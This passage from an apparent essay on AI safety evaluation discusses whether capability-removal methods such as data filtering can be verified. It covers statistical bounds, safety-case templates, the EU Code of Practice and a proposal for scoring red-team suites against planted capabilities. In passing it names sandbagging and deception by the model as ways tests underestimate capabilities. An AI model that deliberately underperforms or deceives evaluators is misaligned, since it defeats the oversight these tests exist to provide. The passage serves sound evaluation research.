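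A method's track record can also lower $p$, but only slowly. By the $(n+1)/(n+2)$ rule, a method that worked on all four earlier models has about an 83% chance of working on the next, and only if that model resembles the earlier ones. Using the track record also risks counting evidence twice. If the only evidence that the method worked before is that similar attacks failed, the record depends on the same suite and misses whatever the suite misses. A developer makes this mistake more directly by lowering $p$ because this model has resisted attacks, then applying the formula to those same attacks.

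If a model was trained on filtered data, an inspector can check the data itself. The estimators work much better there because documents, unlike attackers, don't adapt to get past the inspector. If the inspector reads 3,000 documents drawn at random from the filtered data and finds nothing dangerous, the rule of three gives an upper bound of one dangerous document in 1,000. In a collection of 400 million, that still allows 400,000 dangerous documents. The inspector can get a more useful figure by mixing 1,000 known dangerous papers into the raw data, running the filter and counting how many get through, as long as those papers resemble the ones the filter is most likely to miss.

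Outsiders often can't make even basic checks, because developers often don't publish how much data they filtered out or how much computing they used to do it, as Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) note in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*. They cite research that found one version of filtering ineffective on gpt-oss, OpenAI's family of open models. On current evidence, they think filtering holds up better when it removes a whole field than when it removes a niche topic. They leave open whether a dangerous capability can emerge from harmless documents, so even a perfect filter wouldn't bring $p$ to zero.

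### What safety cases ask for

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a particular use in a particular setting. According to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), Britain's nuclear industry formally introduced safety cases in 1965, and one of their characteristic features is an assessment of confidence in the argument.

For AI models, the relevant safety argument is an inability argument, which holds that a model couldn't cause the harm even with no safeguards in place. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) expected early safety cases to rely on inability and later ones to move away from it as models cross dangerous thresholds. By removing a capability, developers can still use the argument for a model that would otherwise have crossed such a threshold. They usually support the argument with capability tests. In *Towards evaluations-based safety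 cases for AI scheming*, Balesni, Hobbhahn and colleagues (2024) mention that developers could in theory argue from an understanding of the system instead.

*Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) is the most detailed template. It concerns hacking, and one of its claims is that the testers didn't underestimate what the model can do. How hard testers must try depends on the attacker. For the most capable attackers, testers should use the best available prompts, tools and fine-tuning, and stop only when no known approach would predictably bring a large improvement. The template lists several kinds of evidence for this claim: a written record of the process, independent review of the transcripts, adherence to outside guidelines, audits and the results of fine-tuning. It doesn't list the share of known capabilities that the testers' methods recover.

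Goemans and colleagues acknowledge weak points in their template. Attackers may keep their improvements secret, and a government may have better training data than the testers. The template also assumes that too little effort and sandbagging are the only important reasons for underestimating a model. Goemans and colleagues ask how many kinds of test are enough but don't answer the question. A planted-capability score would help answer it, since a team could keep adding kinds of test until the score on sealed plants stopped rising.

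Barrett and colleagues tried putting numbers on a small part of this template. To be 95% sure of a conclusion that depended on seven separate components, they needed to be 99.3% sure of each:

$$0.993^7 \approx 0.95$$

If a case has seven independent components that must all hold, and each is 95% certain, the whole case is only 70% certain. Several lines of evidence for the same claim might give more confidence, because they don't all have to hold. But "the capability is gone" is usually only one component of a case for release, and a 17% doubt about it would be enough to defeat the whole argument.

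A team can measure detection power, but many of the other numbers in such a case have to come from opinion. For example, Barrett and colleagues asked 50 simulated experts, all copies of a small 2024 language model, how likely it was that attackers' better datasets would undermine the testers' results. The average answer was 73%, which is weak evidence.

### What official documents and companies ask for

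The European Commission describes the EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) as a voluntary way for companies to show that they comply with the AI Act. It says the Code's safety and security chapter applies only to the few companies that provide the most advanced models. The *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) on artificialintelligenceact.eu gave 2 August 2026 as the date when the Commission would start enforcing the Act's rules for such models.

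The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) summarises what the Code requires of elicitation. Signatories must use methods that are at least state of the art, minimise underestimation of the model's capabilities and deception by the model, and match both the abilities of likely attackers and the way people will use the model. Examples of methods include fine-tuning, better prompts, tools and more computing time for each answer. The summary includes no figure for how often the methods must elicit a capability known to be present.

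According to the encyclopedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the code's signatories must have independent outsiders evaluate their models, unless a model is similarly safe to one that already complies or they can't find a qualified evaluator. These outsiders could serve as the second team with different blind spots, but only if they use their own methods.

The Future of Life Institute compared the requirement with what eight developers do. The practices it recorded include flexible limits on the length of hacking attempts and, for some tests on weapons-related topics, counting a question as solved if any of five attempts succeeds. Such details help a reader judge how hard a company tried, but not how often the same effort would miss a capability that is present, which is the $1-s$ needed for the calculation.

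Older fields haven't solved this either. Böhme describes meeting a company whose fuzzer helps certify medical devices. The certification scheme didn't specify how much fuzzing was enough or what remaining risk was acceptable, so each security researcher decided from experience. For advanced AI, Barrett and colleagues know of no standard guidelines on how developers should assess their confidence.

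The CSET workshop on AI testing came closest to asking for a measure of the suite. CSET thought it would be extremely valuable to be able to say that one system was red-teamed well compared with another, and suggested that red teams also test an unguarded version of the model. Testing the unguarded version, which is the easiest possible plant, shows only that an attack works when nothing resists it. A shared set of sealed plants, with barriers of varying difficulty, would allow the comparison CSET wants. A regulator could then require each developer to report its suite's score on that set and the budget it used.
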